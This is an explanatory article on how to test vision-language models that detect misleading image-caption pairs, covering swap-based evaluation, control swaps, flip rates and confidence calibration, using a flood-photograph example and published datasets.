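# How vision-language models judge misleading image-caption pairs, and how far their verdicts move when the caption or the image is swapped

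## Misleading image-caption pairs and the models that judge them

A vision-language model (VLM) is an AI model that takes images and text together and answers in text. One use for VLMs is screening posts for misinformation. The model receives an image paired with the caption or claim published beside it, and judges whether the pair is misleading, meaning that it would leave an ordinary reader with a false belief about the event. The model's answer is called the verdict. The verdict alone doesn't show whether the model compared the image with the caption or relied only on the caption's wording. Testers can find out more by replacing either the image or the caption, keeping the other fixed, and checking whether the verdict changes.

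Suppose someone photographed a flooded shopping street several years ago. This week a river floods a different city, and a user posts the old, unaltered photograph with that city's name and "this morning" in the caption.

Posts that pass off old footage as new turn up after most disasters. Flash floods struck the border between Nepal and China on 26 August 2026, and by the next day Nicholas had traced several such posts for the Australian news agency AAP, in *Fake flood footage inundates social media after Nepal disaster*. A Facebook video with more than 360,000 views showed a 2021 landslide in Atami, Japan, and a post on X showed a 2025 mudslide in India.

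### Four cases

The old photograph with the wrong city is an out-of-context image, a real picture that someone presents as showing a different event, place, time or person. The street, the floodwater and everything else visible, including the stranded cars, fit the caption. Only the caption's place and date are false, and the picture may not show either.

If the caption instead said that the streets had stayed dry, it would contradict the photograph itself, and catching the error would take no knowledge of the place or the date. This is probably the easiest case for a model. It is also the least likely to fool readers, who can see the water too, unless the contradiction is small enough to miss, as when the caption puts the water at the upstairs windows and the photograph shows it at the door handles.

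A pair can also mislead when its footage is authentic and shows the right flood, because the real footage lends credibility to a false claim about the cause. Nicholas found a genuine video of the Nepal disaster in a post claiming that the flood was "made by HAARP", a University of Alaska Fairbanks research facility. HAARP cannot control the weather and had nothing to do with the flood, as Full Fact's *HAARP didn't cause the flood on the Nepal-Tibet border* (2026) explains.

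Finally, the picture may be a harmless illustration. For example, a newspaper runs the old flood photograph above a column on how to claim for water damage. The column is not about that street or that year, so the photograph doesn't mislead readers.

These cases show that a mismatched pair is not the same as a misleading one, though the two are easy to confuse. A pair is mismatched when the caption says something that the image does not show or that is untrue of it. Whether the pair misleads depends on what the reader ends up believing.

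| Pair | Mismatch? | Misleading? |
|---|---|---|
| Old flood photograph; caption says the streets are dry | Yes, and visible | Only if the reader overlooks the water |
| Old flood photograph; caption says another city, this morning | Yes, but perhaps not visible | Yes |
| Photograph of this week's flood; caption uses it to support a false story | Not necessarily | Yes |
| Old flood photograph above advice on water damage | Yes, in that the text goes beyond the picture | No |

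The insurance column has a mismatch that misleads nobody. A pair can also mislead without a mismatch. The HAARP post is an imperfect example of this, because its caption names a cause that the footage does not show, which a strict reader could call a mismatch. A clearer example is a photograph of a dam with its gates open, captioned "Water pours through the gates on the morning of the flood". The caption is true and matches the picture, but the pair misleads if the dam stands on a different river from the one that flooded and the post invites readers to blame the operators. A tool that only checked whether captions describe their pictures would pass the dam post and might well flag the insurance column.

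### How a VLM reads a pair

In a common design, an image encoder cuts the picture into a grid of squares and turns each square into a vector, which is a list of numbers. A 336 × 336 pixel picture cut into 14 × 14 pixel squares gives 24 × 24 = 576 vectors. A connecting network then converts these vectors into the format that a language model uses for words. A tokeniser splits the caption and the tester's question into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and each token also gets a vector.

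All these vectors go into one sequence, which passes through a stack of layers. In each layer, the computation at a position can use information from the positions before it. If the picture comes first, what the model computes at the word "morning" can depend on the squares that show water, and what it computes at the end of the question can depend on everything before it. The model then assigns a probability to each possible next token, and the program running it picks one, appends it to the sequence and repeats the process. The verdict is the part of this output that answers the question, which may be a bare "yes" or a paragraph of reasoning with "yes" at the end. If the question also asks how sure the model is, it may write "90%". This stated confidence is also generated text, and it may differ from the probability the model gave to the word "yes".

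This procedure does not guarantee that both the picture and the caption affect the answer. Both are in the sequence, but how much each contributes depends on what the model learned in training.

Even a model that made full use of the pair could get only so much from it. The image may show the script on a shop sign, a number plate or the kind of trees on a hillside. Training may have supplied useful background, such as the fact that the second city has no river, or a memory of the photograph itself if it was widely published. But an ordinary street photograph often contains nothing that shows its date, and training cannot cover a flood that happened afterwards.

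*AMMeBa* (Dufour, Pathak and colleagues, 2024), a survey of fact-checked claims, describes the same difficulty for what it calls context manipulations, meaning false details about when or where an image was made or what it depicts. Such an image typically has no forensic trace, because nobody edited it. Exposing the falsehood requires finding inconsistencies among several claims about the same picture and working out the order in which they appeared, but a single image-caption pair contains only one claim.

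Suppose two posts have the same caption, which says a flood hit a named city this morning. One uses an old photograph from another city, and the other uses a real photograph of this flood. Both photographs show brown water, cars and a shuttered shop with no legible sign. The first post is misleading and the second is accurate, but a model that sees only the image and caption has almost no evidence to tell them apart. It can rely on little more than a rough estimate of how often such posts are false, which doesn't justify high confidence in either verdict.

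*Multimodal Automated Fact-Checking* (Akhtar, Schlichtkrull and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes methods that use only the claim and its accompanying data as evidence from methods that retrieve evidence from elsewhere. Nicholas needed outside evidence, and a reverse image search led from the Facebook post to a news site that had published the Atami footage in July 2021.

### Caption swaps and image swaps

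A caption swap replaces only the caption with a counterpart of known accuracy, and an image swap does the same to the image. To correct the flood pair, a tester can keep the old photograph and write a caption with its true city and year, or keep the caption and use a photograph actually taken in the second city this morning. Either swap makes the pair accurate, so an ideal judge would no longer call it misleading. The tester can also turn an accurate pair into a misleading one, though finding good counterparts takes some care.

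Once a tester has confirmed that the model gives the same answer twice to the same input, a verdict that changes after a caption swap must depend on the caption, since nothing else changed. An unchanged verdict is harder to interpret. After an image swap, the model may have ignored the new photograph, or the new photograph may show nothing relevant that the old one did not, as with the two streets above. In the second case, even a model that examined both photographs closely would have no reason to change its answer.

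### How often the image does the misleading

Image swaps matter most if images contribute much to the falsehood in real misinformation, and they might not, since a false post can carry a picture that adds nothing to its false claim. *Multilingual MultiModal Misinformation* (Borenstein, Warren and colleagues, 2026) examines a similar question using 26,979 posts from the social network X. The posts date from January 2021 to January 2026 and span seven languages, with 58.6% in English. Each had an image and a Community Note, a correction that volunteers on X write and other volunteers rate. The researchers discarded posts whose notes the raters had found unhelpful.

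They then gave the username, text, image and note to Qwen3.5 27B, a VLM with downloadable weights, and asked whether the image helped make the post misleading. They instructed the model to answer yes if removing or replacing the image would change the message or keep readers from understanding it, or if the note objected to how the post described the image. It was to answer no if the image merely illustrated the post, and the prompt gave the example of a politician's official portrait above an invented report of that politician's arrest. They labeled the "no" posts Decorative and used further prompts to sort the rest by mechanism.

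The largest class was Slanted, with over 7,000 posts, more than a quarter of the collection. In a Slanted post, the text identifies the image correctly but draws a false or exaggerated conclusion from it. Decorative came second, and Mismatch, which in this taxonomy means that the post gets the time, place, person or event wrong, came third. Decorative was smaller than Slanted, so it made up less than half the collection, and by this test the image contributed to misleading readers in most posts. If "over 7,000" means fewer than 8,000, the image contributed in about 70% of posts or more.

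The flood pair would count as a Mismatch of place, because the prompt tells the model to choose place when both place and time are wrong. The HAARP post would presumably fall under Slanted, which has a subclass for scientific errors and conspiracies. The old-photograph trick is therefore common on X, but less common than misusing a picture that the post identifies correctly.

Decorative posts mislead through their words, whereas the illustration above the insurance column is harmless. For the invented arrest, swapping the caption should change the verdict, but swapping one official portrait of the politician for another should not.

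These shares come from a model judging what would happen if the image were removed or replaced, without anyone actually changing it. The model was also given the note explaining what was wrong with each post, so the figures describe the role of images in posts that volunteers had already flagged. They don't measure whether a VLM could flag those posts unaided. The labels are also fairly unreliable. Two of the researchers labelled about a hundred posts by hand and agreed on the mechanism in 65.2% of cases. The model's labels matched a human annotator's in 49.1% of cases and its own across repeated runs in 71.9%. When annotators were shown the model's labels and asked whether they were right, they accepted 79.3%, but approving a plausible label is easier than arriving at the same one independently. A better annotator could well change the order of the top three classes, but the labelling errors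 would have to be much larger for either the decorative or the active images to disappear.

An earlier study by Dufour and colleagues also used the idea of a removal test. Its 83 human raters worked through 135,838 English-language fact checks, with data collection ending in November 2023. They counted an image, video or recording as material if, without it, the claim would become incoherent, lose its evidence, become much less effective or disappear. In recent years, about 80% of the claims met that standard. Among manipulated images, context manipulations were the most common type at every point for which the team had enough data. Most of these presented the false context as text on the image itself, so swapping the caption would mean editing the image.

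Borenstein and colleagues also ran their pipeline on 3,629 AMMeBa cases, all chosen because the image played an active part. Mismatch was the most common category in that set. Professional fact-checkers and X's volunteers evidently pick different posts to correct, so shares measured for one group do not apply to the other. Akhtar and colleagues used a different selection of 9,255 fact-checked claims and a different counting rule, and found that only 20.07% of the claims involved images.

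*The Synthetic Media Shift* (Chrysidis, Papadopoulos and Papadopoulos, 2026) offers the closest thing to a current count of out-of-context images. It labels 66,135 pairs of a post and a Community Note about an image, combining keywords in the note with Gemma 3's classification (Gemma 3 is another VLM). Of these, 60.2% were miscaptioned (authentic pictures in misleading contexts), 23.3% edited and 16.3% AI-generated. In a hand-checked sample, the labels for miscaptioned images agreed with the human ones 92% of the time. AI-generated images were growing in number and made up 1.56 times their proportionate share of the most viral posts, against 0.91 for miscaptioned ones, but miscaptioned images were still the majority.

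Differing definitions probably explain much of the gap between that 60.2% and Mismatch's third place on the same platform. "Miscaptioned" covers any authentic picture in a misleading context, which would include much of what Borenstein and colleagues call Slanted. Chrysidis and colleagues also searched for notes that mention a picture, so most posts with a decorative picture would have been excluded before counting.

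Each of these surveys starts from claims that someone has already selected for checking, so none counts the ordinary posts that carry an old or unrelated photograph that misleads nobody. The number of such posts is unknown, and a detector that treats every mismatch as deception would raise a false alarm on each one.

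## Building swapped pairs and deciding what the verdict should do

A tester can check whether a detector treats every mismatch as deception by taking a misleading pair, replacing its caption with one that says more than the image shows but doesn't mislead, and seeing whether the verdict changes. The tester must already know the right verdict for both pairs to interpret the result, so most of the work comes before running the detector.

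### The procedure

The tester starts with a pair already known to be accurate or misleading, and knowing this usually takes evidence from outside the pair. For example, *SAFE-MR* (Ni, 2026) pairs a real aerial image of Mabi in Kurashiki, Japan, taken by Japan's Geospatial Information Authority on 9 July 2018, with an invented caption that assigns it to a 2025 flood in "City A". Because the source record gives the place and date, a tester could also write an accurate caption for the same image. A photograph without such a record is a poor starting point, even if it looks suspicious.

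The next step is to choose whether to swap the caption or the image. A caption swap tests whether the detector responds to the stated place and date, and an image swap tests whether it responds to the photograph. In both cases, the wording of the question, the order of image and text, and the image's size and file format stay the same.

The counterpart should differ from the original in the fact at issue and in as little else as possible. Replacing the second city and "this morning" with the true city and year changes two facts. That's fine for testing whether the detector accepts a correct caption, but if the verdict changes, the tester can't tell whether the place or the date caused it. Captions that correct only the place or only the date help separate the two effects, though either one leaves the pair misleading.

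People then check the new pair with the source record in front of them. They should judge whether the pair misleads, as the detector will have to. If they judge only whether the picture and caption match, they will mark the insurance column as a failure. It also helps to hide the intended label, since Borenstein and colleagues' annotators agreed with the labels far more often when they could see them than when they labeled on their own.

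Finally, the tester writes down how the swap should affect the verdict. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020) adapted this practice from software engineering to test language models. They distinguished invariance tests, in which an edit should not change the answer, from directional expectation tests, in which an edit should move the answer in a stated direction. Without a written expectation, the tester can explain almost any result afterwards, by taking a changed verdict as evidence that the detector picked up the swap or blaming an unchanged one on photographs that were too alike.

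The expected direction of the verdict change should also be recorded for each pair. In an experiment in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), one language model wrote pairs of replies, the first meant to satisfy a scoring rule and the second to violate it, and another model judged them. Across 493 pairs, the judge's verdict moved as intended in 37.7%, didn't change in 39.6% and moved the wrong way in 17.8%. Counting changes without checking their direction would show the judge responding in 55.5% of cases, even though nearly a third of those changes were in the wrong direction.

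### Expected changes for the flood pair

Every row below starts from the old photograph with a caption that places it in the second city "this morning". The detector should label that pair misleading.

| Element replaced | Counterpart | New pair | Expected verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caption | True city and year | Accurate | Changes to "not misleading" |
| Caption | The same false claim in other words | Misleading | Stays "misleading" |
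| Caption | A third city, "this morning" | Misleading | Stays "misleading" |
| Caption | True city, still "this morning" | Misleading | Stays "misleading" |
| Caption | Advice on claiming for water damage, with no place or date | Harmless illustration | Changes to "not misleading" |
| Image | Photograph taken in the second city this morning | Accurate | Changes to "not misleading", if the pair gives any evidence of it |
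| Image | Old flood photograph from a third city | Misleading | Stays "misleading" |
| Image | Photograph of the second city's own flood ten years ago | Misleading | Stays "misleading" |
| Image | The same photograph, saved again | Misleading | Stays "misleading" |

A detector that always answers "misleading" gets six of the nine rows right. The tester therefore also needs a second table that starts from an accurate pair, where such a detector would fail immediately.

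The table omits the caption that says the streets stayed dry because two careful people could disagree about whether it misleads. Leaving such a swap out is better than guessing its label.

The condition attached to this morning's photograph covers the case of the two look-alike streets, where the swap makes the pair accurate but gives the model no new evidence. Ni deals with a similar problem by giving each post two labels, one for whether it is false and one for whether the supplied evidence is enough to decide. If a tester deletes the record showing where a photograph came from, and no other copy of the decisive evidence remains, the post is just as false, but the system should be less likely to give a verdict. Recording both labels for an image swap stops a tester from blaming the detector for missing something the picture never showed.

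### Retrieving a real counterpart

A large archive of news photographs can supply counterparts cheaply. Luo, Darrell and Rohrbach (2021), in *NewsCLIPpings*, automated image swaps in this way, and researchers still test detectors on the resulting dataset. They started from 509,730 captioned photographs that the Guardian, the BBC, USA Today and the Washington Post had published. For each caption, their program looked for a wrong but convincing photograph by one of four routes:

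- It could pick the photograph that best fitted the caption according to CLIP, a model that turns images and texts into vectors and scores how similar they are. For a caption about the Fukushima nuclear plant after Japan's earthquake and tsunami, this route returned a flood in New York.
- It could compare captions with captions and take the photograph that belonged to the closest one. The Fukushima caption then got the president of a Japanese company.
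- If the caption named a person, it could look for the same person on another occasion, choosing the photograph whose own caption resembled the original least. A caption about Angela Merkel got a picture of Merkel at a summit.
- If the caption named nobody, it could match the type of scene. The Fukushima caption got a highway in Chile that an earthquake had destroyed.

The original photograph and its replacement had to be at least 30 days apart, and except on the person route, their captions could not share any names. Both rules were meant to stop the program from retrieving a second, accurate picture of the same event. One finished pair resembles the flood example. Its caption describes a Pakistani army helicopter evacuating flood survivors from a field in Medain, but the photograph shows flood victims wading through a field in Jhang, elsewhere in Pakistan.

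In a first version of the dataset, the wrong photographs tended to fit their captions less well than the right ones, so a detector could have done well by scoring similarity alone. Luo and colleagues filtered the pairs until the wrong photograph scored at least as high as the right one in half the cases. Given a caption and both photographs, the version of CLIP they used for filtering picks the right one 50% of the time, no better than guessing.

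Luo and colleagues also used each caption exactly twice, once with its own photograph and once with a wrong one, so the caption alone gives no clue to the label. In TamperedNews, an earlier dataset that created mismatches by replacing names in news articles, the text alone often did reveal the answer. One task was to decide which of two articles belonged with an image, and Luo and colleagues trained a text-only model on just the names. With altered personal names, it scored 90%, compared with 93% for the original system, which used the images. With altered places, it scored 96%, compared with the original system's 76%. The replaced names evidently didn't fit naturally in the text, and the model could detect that without any picture. Photographs in NewsCLIPpings can still give a slight clue to the label, since a classifier that saw only the images reached 52.9% on the version that mixes the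 four routes equally.

The labels have a different weakness, which is that nobody checked whether each falsified pair would mislead a reader. The program marked a pair as falsified because it had put the pair together from two sources. In one example, the caption says that Muscovites will have to try alternative winter getaways such as Thailand or Vietnam, and the retrieved photograph shows a man with luggage crossing the Brooklyn Bridge in the snow. Some readers would take the man for a Muscovite, but others would take the picture as an illustration of winter, and for them the pair is as harmless as the insurance column.

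Luo and colleagues tested people on 200 pairs, half of them falsified. Five crowd workers per pair judged, without using a search engine, whether the image could belong to the caption. They were right about 96.2% of the genuine pairs but only 35.0% of the falsified ones. All five were wrong on 31 falsified pairs, and the researchers estimated that 67% of these could be solved with more knowledge of the people and circumstances shown. For the other ten or so, the pair may not contain enough information to reach the right answer. Because the workers were asked only about matching, their answers don't settle which pairs mislead.

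Retrieval also leaves most of the image's content uncontrolled. The Jhang photograph differs from the original in light, framing, crowd and season as well as place, and any of these differences might affect the verdict.

*XNote* (2026) raises the concern that synthetic pairs may miss the full complexity of deceptive posts on social media. Scores on real posts are much lower. In *COVE*, Tonglet, Thiem and Gurevych (2025) tested detectors that search the web for evidence. Systems that scored between 87% and 94% on NewsCLIPpings scored between 47% and 58% on 5Pils-OOC, a set of 624 images that human fact-checkers had investigated, where guessing gives 50%. The synthetic construction can't explain all of the drop. NewsCLIPpings consists of good-quality press photographs, mostly from Western settings, and a web search often finds the original article. Most of the fact-checked images come from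 East Africa and South Asia, and their search results are noisier. The gap has since narrowed, but Ni still reports 91.2% on NewsCLIPpings and 75.8% on VERITE, a set of real-world posts, using a score that averages performance on true and false posts. Ni's system was trained on NewsCLIPpings and not on VERITE, which presumably accounts for part of the difference.

### Rewriting the caption

A tester can change a single fact in the caption and leave the photograph as it was. Shekhar, Pezzelle and colleagues (2017), in *FOIL it! Find One mismatch between Image and Language caption*, did this by replacing one noun with a related one, such as "bicycle" with "motorcycle". They replaced a noun only if it appeared in more than one of the human descriptions of the image, so the object was probably prominent. They never inserted an object that annotators had marked as present, since the new caption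 might then have been true. Where several false captions were possible, they kept the one that a captioning model rated most plausible. In a check on 984 image-caption pairs, the majority vote of three people was correct for 92.89%.

Language models now do most of this rewriting. The instructions in *Benchmarking and Evolving Reason-Reflect-Rectify for Reflective Visual Generation* (2026) specify one or two altered details and a change "big enough to be false, but small enough to be plausible". Both projects produce errors that anyone can see by looking at the picture. Those errors can test whether a detector compares image with text, but a caption that calls a bicycle a motorcycle rarely gives anyone a false belief about an event. To imitate the old-photograph trick, the tester has to alter facts that the picture may not show, such as the city or the year, and needs the source record to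 know which version is true.

Rewriting a caption does not control for its style. 5Pils-OOC has one accurate and one inaccurate caption for every image, which gives 624 ready-made caption swaps. The false captions came from claims that fact-checkers had investigated, while GPT-4 wrote the accurate ones from the established facts. Tonglet and colleagues had little choice, because the collection they built on had no accurate captions, but a detector could in principle separate the two groups by style. If a verdict changes from "misleading" to "not misleading" after such a swap, the detector may be responding to the correct city or just to tidy, neutral English. Having the same writer or model produce both captions removes most of the difference in style.

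### Generating the image

An image generator can make a picture of nearly anything, including scenes that no archive holds. In *Seeing Through Deception*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o to rewrite news captions and the image generator FLUX to make replacement images. They also made harmless variants of both. Human checkers agreed with 99.2% of the labels for rewritten captions but only 89.2% of those for generated images.

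A generated image can't turn a misleading news pair, such as the flood pair, into an accurate one. A generated street full of brown water is not a photograph of the second city this morning, even if it resembles the real scene in every detail, and readers who take it for one have been misled about what they are looking at. A generator can still provide false counterparts, or harmless illustrations for something like the insurance column. However, its pictures may contain traces of generation. If the detector has learned to associate those traces with deception, its verdict will change for a reason unrelated to how the picture fits the caption.

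### Control swaps

Control swaps are replacements that should leave the verdict unchanged, such as a faithful paraphrase of the caption. They are worth including because models often change their answers for no good reason.

In *It's Not What the Image Shows*, Omar, Jabarin and colleagues (2026) tested only changes that should not have affected the verdict. Their Misleading-Image Stress Test (MIST) uses 200 English sentences, each containing a phrase that can be used figuratively or literally. In one of them, John is "ready to hit the sack" after a long day. Thirteen VLMs, instructed to decide from the sentence alone, rated each phrase on a four-step scale from fully figurative to fully literal. Each VLM saw every sentence without an image, with an "aligned" image showing the sense used in the sentence, and with a "misleading" image showing the opposite sense. For John's sentence, an aligned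 image would show someone going to bed, and a misleading one would show someone hitting a sack.

Adding an aligned image changed 20.5% of the labels, and adding a misleading one changed 19.4%. Both prompts also gained a paragraph telling the judge not to let the image influence its reading, which might have caused some of the changes. The researchers therefore kept the image and deleted only the paragraph, which changed 11.6% of the labels. All thirteen judges changed more labels when the image was added than when the paragraph was deleted. Random sampling is unlikely to explain the changes, because the models always gave their most probable answer.

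The closest thing in MIST to an image swap is the comparison between the aligned and the misleading image. The two produced different labels in 1,776 of 10,400 cases (17.1%), and only 37% of those labels moved toward the sense shown in the misleading image. Omar and colleagues had expected the images to shift labels toward the sense they showed, which would have put that figure well above 50%.

None of this showed up in overall accuracy. The judges agreed with the majority of human annotators in 54.4% of cases without an image, 53.7% with an aligned one and 54.7% with a misleading one. A tester has to compare verdicts pair by pair, because the judges got about the same number of sentences right in each condition, but not the same sentences.

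A misinformation detector's flip rate is the share of pairs whose verdict changes after a swap. Suppose a detector has a flip rate of 20% on image swaps that should all change the verdict. It may have responded to what the new photograph shows in a fifth of the pairs, or it may just be unstable whenever its input changes. The raw rate can't distinguish these cases, but comparing it with the rate on control swaps can help. If control swaps on the same detector produce a flip rate of 2%, most of the 20% probably reflects something about the new photographs. If they produce 19%, instability could account for almost all of it.

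MIST can't supply the control rate for such a detector, because it tests figurative language, not misinformation. Its images are irrelevant by design, whereas a photograph in a news post is part of what the detector has to judge. MIST's four labels also have blurred boundaries, which leave more room for small shifts than a yes-or-no verdict. Among the seven judges closest to the human annotators, 71% of the movement between the two images stayed on the same side of the line between figurative and literal. The researchers switched off the models' reasoning modes and didn't try an image unrelated to the sentence. Each detector needs its own controls, run with the prompt and settings it will have in use.

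Text edits cause the same trouble. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) swapped the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, and the model DeepSeek-R1 changed 14.9% of its answers. Paraphrasing one sentence in each question changed 14.1%, so the first result is weak evidence of gender bias. Likewise, a verdict that flips after a caption swap may depend on the caption's phrasing rather than its claim. Asking the same question several times is too weak a check. In another of their experiments, 14 of 24 effects were larger than the model's variation from run to run, but 12 of those 14 disappeared when Yang and colleagues compared them with paraphrases.

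Framing can change a model's decisions more often than rewording alone does. *Framing Matters* (2026) compares several ways of framing a decision with paraphrases that keep the framing. Telling the story in value-laden terms raised the flip rate 21.3 percentage points above the paraphrase rate, while making it more vivid added almost nothing.

### Choosing the controls

The control edit should be about as large as the swap. Yang and colleagues found that the flip rate on one medical question rose from 6% to 14% when paraphrases altered 60% of the prompt instead of 5%. A caption swap that changes only the city therefore needs a control paraphrase that changes one or two words, and a complete rewrite needs a complete paraphrase. Likewise, saving the same photograph again is too small a control for an image swap, which replaces every pixel. The old flood photograph from a third city is a better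 control because it changes the whole picture and leaves the pair misleading.

The smaller image control still has a use. The experiments in *What Keeps Vision-Language Models Looking at the Image?* (2026) replaced a model's internal record of one image with the record of another. As a check, the researchers also replaced the record with a fresh copy computed from the same image, and the output stayed word-for-word identical in all 59 runs. If a detector's verdict changes when it receives an exact copy of the same file, something is wrong with the test. The researchers also recolored an object that was irrelevant to the counting question they used. For the flood pair, the equivalent might be recoloring one parked car.

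An edit that is neutral in one task can change the correct verdict in another, so ready-made lists of neutral edits may not carry over. *Are LLMs Ready for Conflict Monitoring?* (2026) uses four kinds of neutral substitution in reports of violent events. Changing "said" to "stated" or "later" to "afterwards" should be safe in a news caption too. The other two, "Monday" to "Tuesday" and "two" to "three", could make an accurate caption false. Even a paraphrase can shift the emphasis or drop a qualification, so the controls need checking as carefully as the other swaps. If the paraphrases change the meaning, the control rate will be too high and the tester may dismiss a real effect as noise.

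A test also needs at least one swap that must change any working detector's answer. Yang and colleagues swapped the patient's gender again, this time asking "Is this patient male?", and the two models they tested changed their answers in 87% and 96% of cases. For the flood detector, a tester could replace the photograph with one of a dry street and ask whether the picture shows water. If the answer stays "yes", the image may not be reaching the model, and there is no point in interpreting the other swaps until the tester knows why.

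## Measuring how far a verdict and its confidence move

A swap can greatly change a detector's confidence without changing its verdict. Suppose a detector gives the flood pair a 95% chance of being misleading, and 55% once the caption has the true city and year. It answers "misleading" both times, so a tester who counted only changed verdicts would miss this drop. To measure it, the tester needs a confidence figure for each pair.

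### Three ways to get a confidence figure

The simplest way to measure a model's confidence is to ask for it. Fauzan and Surya (2026), in *How Murky Before a VLM Knows It Cannot See?*, told models to add a number from 0 to 100 for how confident they were that their answer was correct. Kheddache and Lalonde (2025), in *Effectiveness of Large Multimodal Models in Detecting Disinformation*, had GPT-4o judge news items and add "High", "Medium" or "Low". Any model that writes text can do this, but the scale is coarse. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes a finer version for text models. The model writes its confidence as a decimal, and the researchers average all ten possible first decimal digits, weighting each by the probability the model gave it. This average can show a shift too small to change the written digit.

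The second way is to use the probabilities the model gives to the possible answers. If a model gives "yes" a probability of 0.72 and "no" 0.08, with the rest spread over other tokens, the tester divides by the total for the two answers and gets 0.72 / 0.80 = 0.90. Fauzan and Surya also began the model's reply with "Answer:" so that the next token would be the answer. These probabilities need more care when a model reasons before answering, because after it has written three sentences arguing that the photograph is old, the probability of "yes" will probably be close to 1, whatever the model would have answered at the start. Some commercial services don't reveal these probabilities.

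The third way is to run the same pair several times with random sampling and count how often the verdicts agree. *Can Multiple Responses from an LLM Reveal the Sources of Its Uncertainty?* (2025) defines this confidence as the share of runs that give the most common answer, so eight "misleading" verdicts out of ten give 0.8. Ten runs take ten times as much compute as one and can only show changes in confidence of 0.1 or more. The method is useless if the model always picks the most probable token, because every run then gives the same answer.

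Kheddache and Lalonde's results show how unstable a single run can be. They put 1,000 items from GossipCop, a collection of celebrity news, through GPT-4o three times with the same prompt, and did the same with 1,000 items from AMMeBa. Overall accuracy stayed about the same, but 12% of the GossipCop items and 11% of the AMMeBa items did not get the same verdict all three times. (Their written rule treats ratings of 5 and above as real news, although their prompt defines 9 as highly fake. If this is more than a slip, it affects the accuracy figures but not the share of verdicts that changed.)

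A before-and-after comparison uses two runs instead of three, which lowers the rate of chance disagreement by a third. If an item has probability p of being called fake on any one run, three runs fail to agree with probability 3p(1 − p), and two runs with probability 2p(1 − p). A tester who ran each GossipCop item once before a swap and once after would therefore see about 8% of verdicts change even if the swap had no effect.

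### How far to trust the figures

A detector is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that about 80% of the verdicts it gives at 80% confidence are correct. Expected calibration error (ECE) is the usual measure of how far a detector falls short of this. To compute it, a tester sorts the verdicts into bins by confidence, finds the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each by the number of verdicts in its bin.

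A model can have a low ECE even if its confidence is uninformative. For example, a model that is right 75% of the time and always reports 75% confidence has an ECE of zero, but its confidence doesn't help anyone spot its mistakes. Researchers therefore also report AUROC, which here is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Uninformative confidence gives an AUROC of 50%.

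Dang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Instinct vs. Reflection*, compared stated confidence with answer probabilities in seven VLMs on six sets of multiple-choice questions about images. These four results show how much the comparison varies:

| Model and question set | ECE, answer probability | ECE, stated | AUROC, answer probability | AUROC, stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, MMBench | 4.4 | 37.6 | 90.4 | 45.9 |
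| GPT-4o, MMBench | 7.6 | 6.0 | 91.3 | 69.7 |
| GPT-4o, MMStar | 28.4 | 21.7 | 74.0 | 59.0 |
| InternVL2.5-4B, MMMU-Pro | 39.5 | 28.4 | 31.6 | 77.7 |

On the three general-purpose sets, MMBench, MMStar and ConBench, answer probabilities had a higher AUROC than stated confidence for all seven models. This did not hold on MMMU-Pro, a harder set covering professional subjects, where InternVL2.5-4B's answer probabilities tended to be higher for its wrong answers than for its right ones. GPT-4o's stated confidence had a lower ECE than its answer probabilities on both sets in the table, but was much worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. Dang and colleagues counted a missing confidence figure as 50, which may account for part of Qwen's poor result. The models date from 2024 and 2025, so newer ones may behave differently.

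A model's confidence can stay high when the image no longer supports an answer. Fauzan and Surya added artificial fog to outdoor photographs and asked five small VLMs to identify a boxed object from four options. In the thickest fog, the models did no better than chance, yet four of them had average answer probabilities of 68% to 84% and average stated confidence of 61% to 100%. The fifth was underconfident even on clear images. When given an extra option for images too unclear to decide, the models chose it more often as their accuracy fell. They could evidently respond to the missing visual evidence, but neither confidence measure reflected it for most of them. An image swap that removes all useful visual evidence may likewise barely change a detector's confidence.

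*Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (2026) cites work by Zhao and colleagues, who found that VLMs' stated confidence was nearly 100% for objects that were not in the image.

Training can lower the average calibration error without making confidence respond to the particular case. *VL-Calibration* (2026) trains a model to give one confidence score for its perception of the image and another for its reasoning. The overall score is their harmonic mean, so 0.9 and 0.3 give 0.45. *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence* (Yang, Han and colleagues, 2026) compares a model trained this way with the model it started from, Qwen3-VL-4B. Replacing the model's written description of the image with a different one barely moved its confidence scores in about 40% of comparisons for the original model and 82–90% for the trained one. Replacing the answer instead barely moved them in 58–72% of comparisons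 for the original model and 78–89% for the trained one.

The image stayed the same throughout, so a model that relied on the image rather than a false description could reasonably keep its confidence steady. This explanation is weaker for the replaced answers, because confidence should be higher in a right answer than in a wrong one.

*Linking Perception, Confidence and Accuracy in MLLMs* (2026) trains a model by rewarding it when its confidence differs strongly between an original image and a perturbed copy. A detector trained this way would probably show large confidence shifts after image swaps, but its shifts after control swaps might be nearly as large.

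All of these studies used general image questions or mathematics problems, and there is little evidence about misleading pairs. Kheddache and Lalonde found that GPT-4o gave most of its correct "real" verdicts with high confidence and most of its correct "fake" verdicts with medium confidence. A detector with this habit would usually state higher confidence after a swap that corrects a misleading pair, simply because it is more confident in "real" verdicts.

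Answer probabilities, where available, are probably better for measuring small shifts. Stated confidence is still worth recording if the detector's users will see it, but unchanged stated confidence is weak evidence that the model ignored the swap.

### Counting changed verdicts

The flip rate counts every changed verdict, whether or not the change was an improvement. Imagine a tester who takes 100 misleading pairs and gives each one an accurate caption, so that the right verdict changes from "misleading" to "not misleading". The detector's verdicts come out like this:

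| | "Not misleading" after the swap | "Misleading" after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| "Misleading" before the swap | 45 | 35 |
| "Not misleading" before the swap | 15 | 5 |

The detector changed its verdict on 50 of the 100 pairs, a flip rate of 50%. In 45 of these it moved from one correct answer to another, and in the other five from one wrong answer to another. Its accuracy was 80% before the swap and 60% after it, but it judged only those 45 pairs correctly both times.

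This last figure, the accuracy on both members of a pair, is the most demanding of the four. A detector that always answers "misleading" has an average accuracy of 50% here and never gets both members right. Random guessing gets both right a quarter of the time. When a swap should change the verdict, accuracy on both members equals the rate of flips in the right direction. The two measures differ on control swaps, where the correct verdict stays the same and the detector should not flip.

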